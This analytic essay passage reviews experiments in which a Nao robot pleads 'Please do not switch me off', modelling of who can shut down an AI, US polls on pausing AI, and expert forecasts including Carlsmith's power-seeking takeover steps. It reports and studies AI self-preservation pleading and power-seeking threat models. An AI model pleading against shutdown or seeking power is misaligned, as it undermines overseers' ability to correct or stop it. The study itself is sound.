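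Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested the effect of a robot's plea not to be switched off. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and with the others it kept to the task. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of the participants, the robot replied, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

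Of the 43 people who heard this objection, 13 left the robot on. Only 1 of the other 42 did. People who switched the robot off waited 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. The objection clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain because so few people took part. Among similar students who hear the objection, the true rate of refusal could be from about 19% to 45%.

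Some of the 13 participants who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious whether it would keep talking, were worried about doing something wrong, or had been surprised. One said only that she had the choice. So some of the 13 probably had reasons that had little to do with sympathy.

The second experiment comes closest to replicating the first, but it did not confirm that people hesitate longer before switching off a likeable robot. People took an average of 5.5 seconds to switch off the chatty robot and 8.7 seconds to switch off the businesslike one. The longest average wait, 14.4 seconds, came when the businesslike robot objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that its emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, hesitation partly reflects confusion and is a weaker measure of how alive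 the robot seemed than Bartneck and colleagues assumed.

The two experiments also differed in what the experimenter said. When the experimenter told people to switch the robot off, as in the 2007 experiment, everyone did, but when it was optional, 30% of those who heard an objection declined. Participants also obeyed instructions in other studies that Horstmann and colleagues review. In one, everyone gave a robot the strongest electric shock available, and in another, everyone smashed a small robot with a hammer. A company or court would normally order someone to shut an AI down, so the 2007 result, in which people hesitated and then complied, is probably the better guide to what would happen.

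### From one robot to a service with millions of users

Neither robot did anything its user needed, and no one lost anything when a student switched Nao off. The experiments therefore leave out economic dependence, which is likely to be the strongest reason for keeping an AI running.

They may also understate attachment, because ten minutes is much shorter than the months or years some people spend talking to one chatbot. The protests over GPT-4o show that such attachment can be strong enough to affect a company's decision. But the executives and officials who decide whether to withdraw a model are usually not the people most attached to it.

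The effect of individual reluctance also depends on how many people can switch an AI off and whether they must all agree. Suppose five people oversee an AI that pleads to stay on, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing to switch it off. If any one of them can do it alone, the chance that the AI stays on is about 0.2%. If all five must agree, the chance is 83%. An organisation that expects its staff to be reluctant can therefore largely solve the problem by letting any of several people switch the AI off alone. That would also make accidental and malicious shutdowns more likely, which is a serious drawback for a system that hospitals rely on.

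### Polls on speed, pauses and bans

Most Americans think that AI is moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% said so, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports similar results from February, when 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. The polls used different wording, so the one-point difference is not evidence of a change.

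About the same number support a pause when a pollster describes one and asks for a yes or no:

- Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025. The question said that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. 67% were in favour and 16% were against.
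- Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 and was published by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.
- Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

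Verasight got almost the same result as the Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress, and the Pew and AP-NORC polls show similar concern about speed. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from leading questions, which one might suspect because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI and Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm.

### How the alternatives change the result

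Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative presented. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Many of the questions offered a choice between two policies. The ban in this table would prohibit AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
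|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Polling would support both a campaigner who said that voters prefer a ban by almost four to one and an AI company that said they reject one by three to one. Yes-or-no questions about a pause probably show high support partly because many people take "no" to mean leaving AI alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September 2026 poll, also concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

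However, the standards in the survey would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from evading human control, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. If nobody can do so for twenty years, that amounts to a twenty-year ban. So voters who reject a ban may still support rules that would have the same effect, though some would presumably change their minds once they saw what the rules prevented.

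People also tend to agree with whatever sounds sensible. In an Ipsos survey from March 2026, 66% said that AI development needs to slow down and 76% that people need to keep up with it, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), so at least 42% agreed with both. The two opinions are compatible, but a politician could use them to justify quite different policies. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, one of the main difficulties of studying opinion on AI is that survey results depend on such details.

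Mentioning China does not seem to reverse the result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the October AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. President Trump has opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. The race models depend on what leaders would trade for a lead over a rival, and American leaders may differ from most of their voters on this question.

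Public support for international action is weaker. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. A ban that stopped every capable developer would also need coordination with rivals. All of these polls are American, so we can't tell from them whether people in China would support a pause or whether their government would listen.

### Wanting AI to stop and expecting it to

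Many people who want AI development to stop don't expect it to. Bryson Gillette asked respondents about "expert-level" AI, which would work on its own as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks (close to AGI), and "superhuman" AI, which would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. For expert-level AI, 75% expected people to develop it and 15% expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Since 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 31% both supported the pause and expected people to develop superhuman AI.

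The 23% included people who thought the technology wouldn't progress far enough as well as people who thought governments would step in, so fewer than a quarter of Americans expected governments to prevent superhuman AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, about half of Americans expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, though only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

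These answers do not show that most people think AI can't be stopped. Someone may expect superhuman AI to arrive after a successful pause, once researchers have made it safe, or may think that governments could easily prevent it but won't try. None of these surveys asked whether governments could stop AI if they tried, so they can't separate these views.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish study, asked whether AI development will or will not lead to superintelligent machines that humans can't control. A person might answer "will not" because they believe that superintelligence is impossible, that governments will forbid it, or that people will keep it under control, and the question doesn't separate these reasons. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* asked readers more directly about stopping AI, and 46% of 1,787 said that we must stop its development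 now. The headline comes from readers who think it is too late. Readers chose whether to vote, so the result can't be applied to the general public.

People who know more about AI may be more likely to expect superhuman AI, but the evidence is mixed. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI and 15% expected something to prevent it, compared with 54% and 31% of low scorers. Respondents scored higher if they said that AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, so the test may partly measure how powerful people think AI is. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 36% expected something to prevent superhuman AI, a higher share than in the population as a whole.

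If people give up because they expect to lose, a widespread belief that AI is coming could weaken a movement that has majority support. That belief hasn't prevented such a movement so far. Opposition to data centres became a major issue in the 2026 American elections, and 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a pause. A better test would be whether voters still supported a pause after losing jobs or a medical treatment because of it.

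### What AI experts expect

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who thought we should develop AGI soon agreed more, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale compared with 2.8 for all respondents. Some of the experts who disagreed may have been thinking of an AI that resists being turned off, and others of owners who refuse to turn it off, because the statement doesn't distinguish between the two. Among American voters, 86% told the AI Policy Institute that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

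For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The experts' median estimate for when the chance would reach 50% was between 2040 and 2050. They also gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that, and a 31% chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

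AI Impacts and its collaborators later ran larger surveys with a stricter definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by about 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents in 2023 had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The forecast date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, so an individual date from these surveys deserves little confidence.

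Wording affects experts' answers as well as voters'. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Some respondents may have pictured particular jobs and thought of more obstacles, but the two dates can't both be good estimates of when AI will be able to do all human work.

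Both dates also predate the reasoning models and agents that appeared over the next three years, and were given well before AI began to prove famous conjectures. Newer forecasts from individuals often give much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

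Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had co-written the essay that calls full automation inevitable, so even a committed believer in inevitability can think it is more than a decade away. The podcaster and the researcher followed the same news closely, and their forecasts are about ten years apart, though two people can't represent the field.

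### Carlsmith's separate probabilities

A forecast of one date hides the steps behind it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead estimated a probability for each step of an argument that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation well enough to seek power: 65%.
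2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The first two estimates correspond roughly to the feasibility and motive steps of the inevitability claim, and together they come to 52%. So in 2021 someone who took the danger very seriously thought it only slightly more likely than not that by 2070 people would be able to build such AI and would have strong reasons to do so. Progress since then is a good reason to raise the first estimate substantially.

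The six estimates multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Greater confidence about feasibility and motive can't explain the whole increase, because even if both were certain, the other four estimates would multiply to only 9.9%. Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps.

The list has no separate step for laws or treaties. The fourth step would fail if governments prevented everyone from deploying such systems, but it would also fail if companies built them safely. Readers therefore can't tell from the forecast's six probabilities how likely Carlsmith thought regulation was to succeed.

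### What a forecast assumes about regulation

This problem is worse for forecasts that give only a date. Someone who predicts AGI by 2040 has to guess whether governments will restrict it before then, and how well the restrictions would work. Three forecasters could give the same overall probability for very different reasons:

| Forecaster | Chance of strict regulation | Chance of AGI by 2040 without it | Chance of AGI by 2040 with it | Overall |
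|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A and B think strict regulation would almost certainly prevent AGI until 2040, and only C thinks it would make no difference. Anyone who cites "a 50% chance by 2040" as evidence that regulation would fail is assuming that the forecaster shares C's view. Even a 95% forecast might only mean that the forecaster expects governments not to try strict regulation.

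The large expert surveys partly exclude the possibility that people will stop AI. AI Impacts told researchers to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. It is unclear whether respondents counted a treaty against AGI as such a disruption. If they did, their estimate of 2047 assumes no treaty, and AI Impacts didn't ask how much later the date would be if governments enforced one.
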